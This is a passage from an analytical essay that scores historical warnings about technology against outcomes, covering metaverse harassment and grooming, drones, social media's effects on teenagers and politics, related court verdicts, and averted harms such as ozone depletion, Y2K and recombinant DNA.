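Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021 and invested heavily in worlds that people enter through a virtual reality (VR) headset. Reports of assault followed almost at once. Donovan (2024), in *‘A wake-up call’*, recalls the case of Nina Jane Patel, who said that male avatars had assaulted hers in Meta's Horizon Venues.

Jason Sattizahn, who led safety research on Meta's headsets from 2022, later gave the US Senate some of the company's internal figures. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) reports that 44% of VR users had experienced some harm in the previous three weeks, by their own account. Most of that was fairly mild, with 39% of users reporting rudeness, but 14% reported physical sexual advances. Among women, 23% reported verbal sexual advances, compared with 9% of men. Sattizahn did not give the sample size or explain how Meta chose the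 users. He also said Meta told him to erase evidence that adults had demanded sex acts from children in Germany. Meta rejected his account as a false narrative built on selected documents, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies of safety and other social issues in VR since 2022.

An independent survey gives similarly high rates. Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin questioned a nationally representative sample of 5,005 Americans aged 13 to 17. Galoustian (2024), in *Dangers of the Metaverse and VR for U.S. Youth Revealed*, reports that 44% had met with hate speech or slurs, almost 19% with sexual harassment, and 18.1% with grooming or predatory behaviour. A reader could easily take these as shares of all teenagers. Science News Explores' *For teens, virtual reality worlds aren’t all fun and games* describes rates from the same survey as shares of teenage VR users, and only 32.6% of the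 sample owned a headset. If the grooming rate applies to owners, the share of all American teenagers is

18.1% × 32.6% = 5.9%

That is about one in 17, which is still many children. But the survey's categories are broad, so a single unpleasant approach by a stranger may count as much as a year of manipulation.

Sattizahn's figures show that a high rate of harm need not mean many victims. Horizon Worlds, Meta's main social world, never had more than a few hundred thousand users, according to NDTV's *Meta To Shut Down Horizon Worlds Virtual Reality Platform By June*. If it had 300,000 users and the 44% rate applied there, about 132,000 people would have reported harm over three weeks. On Facebook Marketplace, where people buy and sell second-hand goods, Sattizahn found that only 9% of users had a bad experience in a month. But Marketplace had about a billion users, so he estimated that 90 million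 were affected.

The VR industry has grown less than Meta hoped, according to Ryan's *Our Renewed Focus in 2026*, written for the company, which also said that its virtual world, Horizon Worlds, would become almost entirely a phone product. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would remove Horizon Worlds from its headsets in June. *Meta U-turns on Horizon Worlds VR shutdown after user backlash* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the company reversed the decision about a day later after users protested, but promised only limited support.

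### What the courts have and have not confirmed

Prosecutions are an unreliable test of whether the harm was real because they depend on what the law forbids. In May 2007 a woman told Belgian police that someone had raped her avatar in Second Life. The public prosecutor took an interest, but no conviction is known to have followed. British police opened their first investigation of this kind after a girl under 16 said that several men had attacked her avatar while she was wearing a headset. Officers compared her distress to that of someone physically assaulted. The Next Web's *Why sexual assaults in the metaverse are so hard to prosecute* (2024) quotes lawyers who saw little chance of a prosecution. PC Gamer's *UK police begin first-ever investigation into sexual assault in the metaverse* explains that English law defines sexual assault as physical touching, and an avatar cannot physically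 touch anyone.

Grooming is different because sending sexual messages to a child is a crime on any platform. Vibe 107.6's *Man jailed after grooming 14-year-old girl on Roblox gaming app* reports that Carlo Tritta was jailed for 28 months. He was 18 when he began messaging the girl on Roblox, an online world popular with children. He won her trust, also messaged her on other services, and persuaded her to send sexual images. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2024 that American police had arrested at least two dozen people since 2018 on suspicion of abducting or abusing children they had met or groomed through Roblox. The platform had 89 million daily users in 2024, according to *Sexual violence in the metaverse*.

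Williams's warning about grooming therefore came true even on strict scoring. Offenders in an online world used the method he described, although he had expected realistic graphics to attract users and Roblox's are cartoonish. He was also right that more users would mean more victims. His warning would have seemed overblown if judged by the later history of Second Life, even though children faced the same danger elsewhere.

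The dispute over avatar assault is about what counts as harm. In 2008 the law professor Orin Kerr argued that virtual worlds are essentially games, and that criminal law should apply only when harm extends outside the game. Warren and Palmer similarly wanted proof of a measurable and substantial effect on the real person. In *Everything New is Old Again*, Putnam and Martin (2025) accept that harm must extend outside the game, but argue that people already suffer such harm and that anonymous offenders are hard to trace among so many brief encounters. Legba's tears and the British girl's distress were outside the game in any ordinary sense. The warning that attacks on avatars can hurt people came true, and the surveys suggest that sexual harassment is common among headset users. A warning that such attacks would become common in society at large has not come true so far.

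### Drones as weapons

In *Threat of Terrorism Using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2004), the Russian arms-control researcher Eugene Miasnikov argued that terrorists could prepare an attack with a small drone in secret, launch it from almost anywhere, and reach targets protected against ground attack. He also feared that they would use drones to spread chemical or biological agents over a city. Four years later, Brian Jackson and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, called drones a niche threat because terrorists usually had simpler ways to do the same damage.

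The first part of Miasnikov's warning came true in Iraq. In October 2016 an Islamic State drone with a hidden bomb exploded near Mosul, killing two Kurdish fighters and wounding two French soldiers. Within months the group was dropping grenades from small shop-bought drones with four rotors. The American general Raymond Thomas later described a 24-hour period in which about 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. In August 2018 two drones carrying explosives blew up near a military parade in Caracas while Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was speaking. He was unhurt, but the government reported that seven soldiers were injured. The Caracas attack was closer to what Miasnikov had in mind, because Islamic State was fighting as an army when it used its drones.

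Terrorists have not used drones to poison a city. Outside war zones, they have killed far more people with bombs, guns and vehicles than with drones, so RAND's reassurance has also held up fairly well there.

Armies have done by far the most harm with drones. In Ukraine, pilots on both sides watch through a camera as they fly cheap drones into vehicles, trenches and individual soldiers. UN human rights monitors found that short-range drones had killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 by the end of April 2025. Miasnikov warned that small drones would kill people, but he was writing about terrorists, so these deaths confirm his warning only if it is scored loosely. The distinction matters in practice because police who follow his advice might stop an attack on a parade but could do nothing about an invading army.

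### Collisions and closed airports

In December 2014 Lee Moak, then president of the Air Line Pilots Association, told a committee of the US Congress that small drones could cause a disaster by colliding with airliners. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, worried more about excessive caution. In a 2018 report, which Thierer praised on Technology Liberation Front, they complained that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had almost no tolerance for risk from drones, and pointed out that nobody grounds aeroplanes because there are birds in the sky.

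The comparison with birds is only partly reassuring, because birds do sometimes bring down aircraft and drones are harder than birds. FAA-funded computer simulations published in 2017 showed that a drone does more structural damage than a bird of the same weight, mainly because of its motors, battery and camera.

Still, drone collisions have done much less harm than Moak feared. In September 2017 a hobby drone struck an army helicopter near Staten Island. Three weeks later a drone hit a small passenger plane with eight people on board as it approached Quebec City. In 2021 a Canadian police drone hit a light aircraft near Toronto, and in January 2025 a drone made a hole in the wing of a plane fighting the Los Angeles fires. All four aircraft landed safely. In the decade after Moak spoke, people bought millions of drones, and none is known to have brought down an airliner by hitting it. This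 is good evidence that such a disaster is rare, but weaker evidence that the danger was never serious, because height limits and no-fly zones around airports may have prevented some collisions.

Drones did play a part in the loss of one airliner. In December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines jet was damaged while approaching the Russian city of Grozny during a Ukrainian drone attack. It crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. President Vladimir Putin acknowledged the following October that Russian air-defence missiles, fired at the drones, had exploded near the plane. Moak's warning came true after ten years on loose scoring, but not on strict scoring, because no drone touched the aircraft.

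Drones have more often disrupted air travel by making airports close. Gatwick, near London, shut for about 33 hours just before Christmas 2018 after people reported seeing drones. The closure affected about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers, and police never found a drone or identified a culprit. Copenhagen closed for about four hours in September 2025, Munich suspended flights on two consecutive nights in early October, and Brussels closed temporarily in November. In many such cases nobody has established who flew the drones, and in some it is doubtful that there were any. Ukrainian drone attacks have also repeatedly closed Russian airports.

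Not every airport closure supports Moak's warning. Managers close an airport because they fear a collision, so a closure shows that they took the warning seriously but is weak evidence of how likely a collision was. If the disruption caused by a precaution counted as the harm, any warning that frightened enough people would count as having come true.

### Drones that watch and drones that choose

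In December 2011 Jay Stanley and Catherine Crump of the American Civil Liberties Union warned that cheap drones could make aerial surveillance a routine part of American life unless lawmakers set limits. By 2020 researchers at Bard College had counted 1,578 state and local police, fire and other public safety agencies that had acquired drones. But the agencies mostly use them for particular incidents, such as a car crash or a search for a missing person.

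Piloted planes have come closest to keeping a whole American city under constant surveillance. In 2016 a private company secretly photographed large parts of Baltimore for the police from a small Cessna. The police could use the images to trace the movements of people and cars backwards and forwards in time. The flights resumed openly in 2020, and a federal appeals court ruled against the programme the next year. Stanley and Crump had foreseen the loss of privacy but expected it to come from drones. It is still unclear whether ordinary police drones have changed American life in the way they feared, partly because there is no agreed way to measure lost privacy.

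Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, warned in *The Guardian* in 2007 that armies were moving towards robots that would decide for themselves whom to kill. The evidence from Ukraine comes closest to what he described. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so manufacturers have added software that guides the drone through the last part of its flight to a target a person has already chosen. But *New Scientist* reported in October 2023 that drones from the Ukrainian company Saker had found and attacked targets without human help, on a small scale. Ukraine's military intelligence said in June 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could also search for and select targets on its own. In 2021, UN experts had described a similar weapon in Libya but did not establish that it had killed anyone.

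Such weapons therefore exist, and armies have used them. Outsiders can seldom confirm whether a person approved an attack, because the explosion and wreckage look much the same either way. By a strict standard, Sharkey's warning should remain undecided but leaning towards true, though it can count as correct after about 16 years if software that only guides the final approach also qualifies.

### Nine warnings scored twice

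The table shows the result for each of these warnings under both rules. Where the results differ, the delay given is for the harm that meets only the loose rule.

| Warning | Date | Strict scoring | Loose scoring | Delay to first harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on avatars hurt the people behind them (Dibbell) | 1993 | Came true | Came true | Below zero |
| Adults groom children in virtual worlds (Williams) | After 2006 | Came true | Came true | At most about 12 years |
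| Fraud in virtual worlds costs users real money (Elliott) | 2008 | Came true | Came true | Below zero |
| Drug dealers and terrorists launder money through Second Life (Elliott) | 2008 | Undecided | Came true: fraudsters used *Counter-Strike* | 11 years |
| Terrorists attack with small armed drones (Miasnikov) | 2004 | Came true | Came true | 12 years |
| Terrorists spread chemical or biological agents by drone (Miasnikov) | 2004 | Undecided | Came true: they used explosives | 12 years |
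| A small drone destroys an airliner by hitting it (Moak) | 2014 | Undecided | Came true: a missile meant for drones hit one | 10 years |
| Police drones bring routine surveillance (Stanley and Crump) | 2011 | Undecided | Came true: police used piloted planes | 5 years |
| Machines decide whom to kill (Sharkey) | 2007 | Undecided | Came true: software guides the final approach | About 16 years |

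Four of the nine warnings (44%) came true on strict scoring, and all nine did on loose scoring. Two of the four strict successes, the warnings about avatar attacks and fraud, described harm that had already happened. Excluding them lowers the strict share to two of seven (29%) and leaves the loose share at 100%. These percentages do not estimate how often warnings in general come true, because all nine are well-known warnings about two notorious technologies.

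The loose rule is suspect because it counts every warning as correct. Almost any popular technology will eventually help a criminal or contribute to someone's death, so a warning judged that loosely will almost always come true. The strict rule can also be unreasonable. If a soldier's drone hit an airliner, few people would call Moak's warning wrong just because he had hobbyists in mind.

A compromise is to require the same mechanism and the same kind of victim but allow a different actor. The warning about money laundering then counts as true, because criminals moved dirty money through virtual goods, and the share of warnings that came true rises to five out of nine, or 56%. The warnings about chemical attacks, airliners and surveillance remain undecided because the mechanism was different. Under this rule, Miasnikov's warning about armed drones also counts as partly true, because armies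 in Ukraine killed civilians with the kind of weapon he had described.

How a harm happens usually matters more than who causes it, because precautions depend on how it happens. Stronger windscreens and engines might save an airliner that hits a drone, whoever is flying the drone, but they would not protect it from an air-defence missile. To protect airliners from missiles, governments have to close the airspace before the shooting starts.

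## Social media and the problem of a disputed harm

Researchers who have read the same studies of social media disagree about whether the predicted harm has occurred. This makes social media a harder case than armed drones, where people mostly agree on what happened and disagree about whether it matches the warning. Courts and governments have also reached their own conclusions, so a court can accept a warning as true while scientists still consider it undecided. Two early warnings about life online, one about wellbeing and one about political division, are old enough to follow in detail.

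### The Internet Paradox

In 1995 and 1996 Robert Kraut, Sara Kiesler and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave computers and internet access to families in Pittsburgh. Software recorded each person's time online, and the participants answered questionnaires about their mood and social life before they started and again in May 1997. *Internet paradox* (1998) covers 169 people in 73 households. Those who used the internet more began talking less with their families, their social circles shrank, and they grew lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called this a paradox because the families went online mainly to communicate, which usually does people good.

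*The New York Times* reported the study on its front page under the headline "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace". But the changes were small. According to the publisher ABC-CLIO, the average participant's local social circle fell from 24 people to 23. The study also had no comparison group of families without the internet, so the researchers could only compare heavier and lighter users.

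Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues surveyed the families again in 1998 and reported that most of the bad effects had gone (*Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, 2001). Heavier internet use went with rising depression over the first 12 to 18 months, but with falling depression afterwards. Loneliness also rose with use at first, but later showed no link to it. Only stress was still higher among heavier users. Kraut suggested this might be because email was one more thing on their to-do list (Carnegie Mellon News, *New Study Finds Internet Use To Be Less Depressing, But Stressful*, 2001).

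The team also tried to run a randomized experiment, offering free internet service to half of a group of households that had just bought computers and $225 to the other half. Within six months, 84% of the households that got the money had gone online, compared with 94% of those with free service, so the two groups' internet access was too similar for a useful comparison. In the wider sample, which included people who had bought televisions, heavier internet users generally did better than lighter ones. Extraverts who used it more became less lonely, but introverts who used it more became lonelier.

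The 1998 warning was probably a false alarm about lasting effects on most users, but it may have been true of newcomers in 1995, when few of their friends and relatives were online. Home access in the United States more than quadrupled over the next three years, and Kiesler and colleagues could not tell whether the internet had improved or the families had learned to use it. The correction took only about three years because the same researchers went back to the same people. Orben's account of media research would not lead us to expect this.

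### Warnings about teenagers

In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics warned of "Facebook depression" among teenagers. The psychologist Jean Twenge gave a similar warning in *The Atlantic* in 2017, and Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) led parliaments to debate the issue. In US government surveys, the share of 12- to 17-year-olds who had suffered a major depressive episode in the past year did rise, from 8% in 2010 to about 16% in 2019.

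Haidt and Rausch (2026) make the most ambitious case against the platforms in *Social media is harming adolescents*. They present seven lines of evidence and ask whether social media is reasonably safe for children, which they call the "product safety question". In After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media*, they say they structured the argument like a civil trial because they knew thousands of actual trials were coming. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* points out that this question is separate from whether anyone can measure an effect on teenagers as a whole, and that the two sides are often arguing about different questions. A toy that injures one child in a thousand is unsafe, but it won't noticeably change a national average. Haidt and Rausch also argue that the harm from social media is large enough to show up across the population.

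Studies that compare heavy and light users find a weak link between social media use and depression. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) cites earlier reviews that found correlations of 0.11 to 0.17 between depression and time on social media. Squaring those figures shows that time on social media is associated with 1% to 3% of the variation in depression. The platforms may not cause even this small association, since unhappy teenagers may go online more.

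Following the same children over time helps to show whether heavier social media use or the harm came first. A meta-analysis in *JAMA Pediatrics* of 153 such studies, summarised in epocrates' *Social media use tied to health and development risks in youth* (2026), linked heavier use to depression, self-injurious thoughts and lower school achievement. The link to depression was strongest in early adolescence. But researchers at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no sign that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression a year later. Neither study can rule out a third factor, such as trouble at home, that causes both heavier use and the harm.

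### Experiments in which people leave

A randomised trial avoids that problem by assigning some people at random to use social media less. May and colleagues pooled ten trials with 1,491 participants. After adjusting for the chance that failed trials had gone unpublished, they found that people who cut back had depression scores a quarter of a standard deviation lower than those who did not (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores differ). The effect in individual trials can be much smaller. In the largest, run before the 2020 US election, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to stay off the site for six weeks, and an index of the users' happiness, anxiety and depression improved by only 0.06 standard deviations.

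The last column of the table gives the chance that a random person who cut back is better off than a random person who did not, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. If social media had no effect, the chance would be 50%.

| Evidence | Participants | Improvement, in standard deviations | Chance of being better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and colleagues: depression, ten trials | 1,491 | 0.25 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.41) | 57% |
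| *Digital bridges to social connection*: loneliness, five trials | Young people | 0.24 (−0.02 to 0.50) | 57% |
| Allcott's 2018 trial: wellbeing after four weeks off Facebook | About 2,700 | 0.09 | 53% |
| Allcott's 2020 trial: emotional state after six weeks off Facebook | About 20,000 | 0.06 | 52% |

Critics call these effects small, but Haidt and Rausch disagree. Small average effects can matter a great deal when nearly everyone is exposed. Suppose that 8% of teenagers are depressed, as in 2010, and that social media then makes every teenager worse by 0.25 standard deviations. The share past the same threshold rises to 12.4%, which would account for more than half of the increase up to 2019. If the true effect is 0.06 standard deviations, the share rises only to 8.9%, which would account for about an eighth of the increase. Much of the dispute over whether social media changed a generation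 therefore depends on which estimate is closer to the truth, and on whether either applies to children.

The larger number is probably too high. People know when they have given up Instagram, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. In the trials that May and colleagues pooled, quitting entirely also helped only about half as much as cutting back, which is odd if the platform itself causes the harm. That difference could be due to chance, or people who quit may also lose something they value.

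But the trials could also miss most of the harm, because they lasted weeks and their participants were mostly adults. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) gathered 32 articles on such trials, all of which tested students or other adults, with an average age of about 23. The British government commissioned pilots with 13- to 17-year-olds, one of which limited them to 15 minutes a day. However, Savanta's study of these pilots, *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), was qualitative, so it cannot provide an effect size.

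The more basic difficulty with trials of individuals is that a person who leaves a platform still lives among people who have stayed. If social media harms teenagers by emptying the parks and making everyone else unavailable, a girl who deletes her account alone may be lonelier than before. Damian Santomauro, who leads the measurement of mental disorders for the Global Burden of Disease study, said in Think Global Health's *The Rise of Social Media Bans* that weak results do not surprise him, because the studies begin in a world that social media has already changed. This is a fair reason to think the trials can't rule out a larger effect, but it isn't evidence of harm.

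### Australia's age limit

A whole country giving up social media at once would be a much better test. Since December 2025, Australia has required the main platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Researchers at the University of Newcastle surveyed 408 adolescents before the law took effect and three months after. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Daily use held steady among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds. A larger government survey, cited by Think Global Health, found that account ownership among children aged 10 to 15 fell from 52% to 42%.

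Some readers took these results as a blow to Haidt's case, but they are results about compliance. If few children stopped using social media, few could have benefited, however harmful it is. Suppose that every child who gave up an account became less depressed by 0.25 standard deviations. With ten children in a hundred giving one up, the average over all children would improve by

0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025 standard deviations

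A survey that drew fresh samples before and after would need about 25,000 children in each sample to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small change. Unless enforcement improves, Australia may go for years without learning whether the warning behind its law was right. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes research suggesting that the age at which children start may also matter, and any benefit of starting later would take even longer to appear.

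### Echo chambers

The law professor Cass Sunstein gave the second warning in his book *Republic.com* (2001). He feared that people would use the internet to filter out views they disliked. He had some early evidence, since only nine of the 60 political websites he examined linked to sites on the opposing side. He combined this with a finding from psychology that people who discuss an issue only with those who agree with them tend to adopt more extreme opinions. The warning therefore makes two claims, that people will sort themselves into like-minded groups online and that this will push their opinions further apart.

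The first link has held up fairly well on social media. Meta let outside academics study Facebook from the inside for the 2020 election. They found that audiences for political news were strongly divided by ideology. They also found that the typical user got about half of all content from like-minded friends, pages and groups and about 15% from people on the other side, so exposure was skewed but not completely one-sided.

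The same project found little evidence for the second link, between what people see in their feeds and their political attitudes. In an experiment with more than 23,000 consenting users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the share of like-minded content in people's feeds from 54% to 36% for three months. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations. Another team replaced the algorithm's ranking with a chronological feed. People spent less time on the site, but their opinions did not change. Allcott's experiment, in which people left Facebook for six weeks, did not noticeably reduce polarisation either, although his similar trial in 2018 had made users' views on policy less polarised.

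Evidence from outside the platforms also counts against Sunstein's mechanism. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed in 2017 that polarisation had grown most among the oldest Americans, who used the internet least. In Bosnia, people who left Facebook for a week came to think worse of other ethnic groups, apparently because their offline lives were more segregated than their feeds.

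Still, three months is a short time to undo opinions formed over decades. Critics of the 2020 experiments also pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed contained less of it than usual. And the harm may come more from seeing hostile posts than from seeing like-minded ones. In 2024 another group reordered the feeds of about 1,250 volunteers on X for ten days, and those who saw fewer hostile posts warmed towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Sunstein's warning that online sorting would push people to extremes remains unresolved after 25 years. The experiments provide some evidence against such an effect over a few months, but nobody has tested the effect of feeds over twenty years.

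### What the juries decided

Several courts have now considered whether Facebook hurt children, but none has been asked to rule on whether it polarised America. On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta for hiding the full extent of its apps' harm to mental health, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. A day later a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* puts her award at $6 million.

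The companies asked for a new trial, and the judge refused in June (Sunil, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube appealed a few days later.

In August the New Mexico judge ruled that Meta had helped fuel the state's youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay another $567 million for treatment and prevention, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). Later that month, about a week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. It also promised, among other things, a hard cap on children's daily use and no push notifications during school hours, according to Ortutay's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). In late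 October it settled with the plaintiff in the second Los Angeles test case during jury selection, which left Snap, the maker of Snapchat, as the only defendant. New Mexico also won a $25 billion order against Meta that month, but that case was about privacy and content moderation, so it has no bearing on wellbeing (AP, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026).

### One plaintiff and a population

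Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects that the juries relied on a claim about addiction that experts keep disputing. The objection has some force, because a platform cannot have harmed this young woman in that way unless it can cause that kind of harm. But the Los Angeles jurors did not have to decide how often it does.

In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff must show that her claim is more likely true than not. Take the larger trial result again, under which social media raises the rate of depression from 8% to 12.4%. Among 1,000 teenagers, 124 would be depressed, and 80 of those would have been depressed anyway. For a depressed teenager picked at random, the chance that social media tipped the balance would be

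44 / 124 = 35%

That falls short of the civil standard, even though the harm to the population would be enormous. A plaintiff therefore needs evidence about herself, such as when she started using social media, how long she spent online and what else was going wrong in her life. California law helps her by requiring her to show only that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which leaves room for other causes.

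An average can also hide serious harm to a few children. If five children in a hundred get worse by a full standard deviation and the other 95 each improve by about a twentieth of one, the average does not move. A perfect national study of averages would find no effect, yet a jury would be right to award damages to one of the five. The Pittsburgh results for introverts and extraverts suggest that such a split can occur in practice.

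Even many verdicts would not show how many children social media has harmed, because nobody picks test cases at random. The New Mexico jury was mainly judging what Meta had told the public, and a company can mislead people about a risk that later turns out to be small. The judge's August ruling comes closest to a finding about a population, but it is one judge's reading of the evidence in one state. The settlements established even less, since a company may pay to avoid a trial whether or not it caused harm.

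Large legal settlements have followed both well-established harms and harms that later research did not support. Think Global Health ranks Meta's deal with the states second only to the tobacco settlement of 1998, which came decades after scientists had agreed that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1991, a California jury awarded more than $7 million to a woman who blamed her silicone breast implants for a connective tissue disease, and in 1994 manufacturers agreed to a settlement worth over $4 billion. Large studies then did not find the link, and an expert committee of the US Institute of Medicine rejected it in 1999, although implants do cause other problems, such as ruptures.

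### The same warnings under three standards

The table dates the warning about teenagers from 2011. Counting from Twenge's article in 2017 would shorten each of its delays by six years.

| Warning | Scientific agreement | Legal liability | Government action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet use makes people lonely and depressed (1998) | Probably a false alarm for most users, after about 3 years | None | None |
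| Social media damages teenagers' mental health (2011) | Undecided after 15 years, leaning towards a small average harm | Came true after 15 years, with appeals pending | Came true after 14 years, when Australia's law took effect |
| Online echo chambers push people to political extremes (2001) | Undecided after 25 years, leaning against | None | Partly, after 22 years, when EU rules required large platforms to offer a feed not based on profiling |

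The British government accepted liability for lung cancer caused by asbestos long after the science was clear, but with social media, liability and legislation have both come before the science is settled. This could mean that officials have finally learned to act before the proof is complete, as the European Environment Agency wanted, or that they have joined a panic.

Scientific agreement is the best of the three tests of whether a harm occurred, because only researchers are trying to answer that question for everyone exposed. It is also the slowest, and researchers may never reach it if no unexposed group is left for comparison. Legal liability is decent evidence that a company behaved badly, but weaker evidence of how many people it hurt. Government action is hardly evidence of harm at all; the laws against comic books, for example, did not prove that Wertham was right.

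## Warnings that were acted on

An averted harm looks like a false alarm afterwards, but three kinds of evidence can help show what would have happened if nobody had acted. Scientists may have measured the mechanism and can estimate how much harm it would have done. Some people or places may have gone without the precaution and can serve as a comparison group. Some of the harm may also have occurred before anyone acted. The mix of evidence differs for the warnings about the ozone layer, the year 2000 computer fault, genetic engineering and swine flu.

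### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom can destroy one ozone molecule after another, and losing ozone lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Public alarm led to a ban on CFCs in spray cans by the late 1970s, but by 1980 production was rising again because manufacturers needed the gases for refrigerators and foam. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing each spring. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFC production, and later amendments ended most of the production.

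Scientists had predicted a gradual thinning of the ozone layer, but the hole over Antarctica surprised them because their models had left out the reactions that cause it, which happen on cloud particles in extremely cold air. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that prompted new regulation, is therefore only partly right to describe the Antarctic loss as predicted.

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2008) simulated a world with no 1974 warning and no treaty. It assumed that production of CFCs and similar gases grew by 3% a year from 1974, although CFC production had previously been growing by 12–17% a year. In the model, the world loses 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2060 the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes. A simpler model with different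 chemistry and physics gave similar results.

The figure for 2020 is more useful than the one for 2065. At 3% growth a year, production in 2065 would be nearly 15 times what it was in 1974, and governments would hardly have let the hole spread for 80 years. The hole would have alarmed people in the 1980s even if Molina and Rowland had never published. The model therefore estimates how much damage regulation prevented, while the early warning deserves credit only for making regulation come sooner. The warning gave scientists an 11-year head start on the hole. Newman and colleagues credit an international assessment in 1985 with establishing the consensus behind the treaty.

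Recent measurements also support the mechanism, but a single year is a poor test. According to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, the 2025 hole was one of the least severe in over two decades. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American agency that tracks the hole with NASA, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. One of NASA's scientists estimates that with the chemical levels of the year 2000, the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger, or about 10–20% more than its average area of 9.6 million. WMO expects Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

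### The year 2000 fault

Computers that stored years as two digits might treat 2000 as 1900, so warnings about the problem could, unusually, give an exact date. The programmer Bob Bemer published a warning in 1971, but concern became widespread only after the consultant Peter de Jager published an article called "Doomsday 2000" in 1993.

The Y2K fault was real. Audits of 100,000 British PCs in 1998 found that a quarter could not handle the date change. Some machines had already failed, including a Michigan grocer's tills, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Frank Petersmark, an executive at the insurer Amerisure, said in Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?* that the code his company examined would certainly have failed without repairs. He had reason to defend his spending, but engineers could check such claims by setting a computer's clock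 forward.

Estimates of the worldwide cost of Y2K range from about $300 billion in The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* to nearly £400 billion (over $600 billion at the time) in The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000). Britain alone spent about £20 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* When 2000 arrived, the failures were scattered. The United States lost data from some spy satellites for hours. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received incorrect estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome.

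Countries that had prepared much less did about as well. According to Nextgov (1999), members of the US Congress had expected China, Russia and Italy to suffer most, and the Russian defence ministry had decided to skip the line-by-line check of its programs for lack of time. The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* reported that Italy's government started its programme only in January 1999, when a minister apologised for the late start. None of the three countries had a disaster. Maggie Parent, who represented the bank Morgan Stanley in an international Y2K group, said in *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* that the group had expected "some significant blowouts".

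If unrepaired computers could have brought down power grids and banks, this should have happened in some of these countries. It did not, which is good evidence against the most frightening predictions but weaker evidence that the repairs were pointless. The CFO argues that developing countries and Russia relied less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. Countries that started late could also install software that American and British customers had already paid to have fixed. They were therefore a flawed comparison group, like the households in Kraut's experiment that went online without the free service.

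Small firms make a better comparison, because many relied on computers and were in the countries that spent the most. An estimated 1.5 million small American businesses made no repairs, yet on the first working day of 2000 the government's Small Business Administration received only about 40 calls about computer problems, roughly its usual number. A shop can correct a wrong date on an invoice by hand, but a bank can't do that for millions of accounts, so the shops' experience is weak evidence of whether the banks needed their repairs.

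As with mobile phones, there were two warnings here. One was that many large, old systems would malfunction, a harm that was probably averted. The other, that society would break down, was a false alarm. Nobody has established how much of the spending was necessary.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species and copy them inside bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Paul Berg's group at Stanford planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*. Some biologists feared that such bacteria might escape and spread disease. Many of these researchers were biochemists, who had less experience than microbiologists in handling dangerous organisms.

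In 1974 Berg and other leading scientists called for a voluntary pause until a conference could assess the risks. The conference met at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, it adopted two principles, that scientists should build containment into the design of each experiment and that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier work required special rooms or strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Scientists agreed to put off the most dangerous experiments, such as copying genes from highly lethal organisms. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in 1976.

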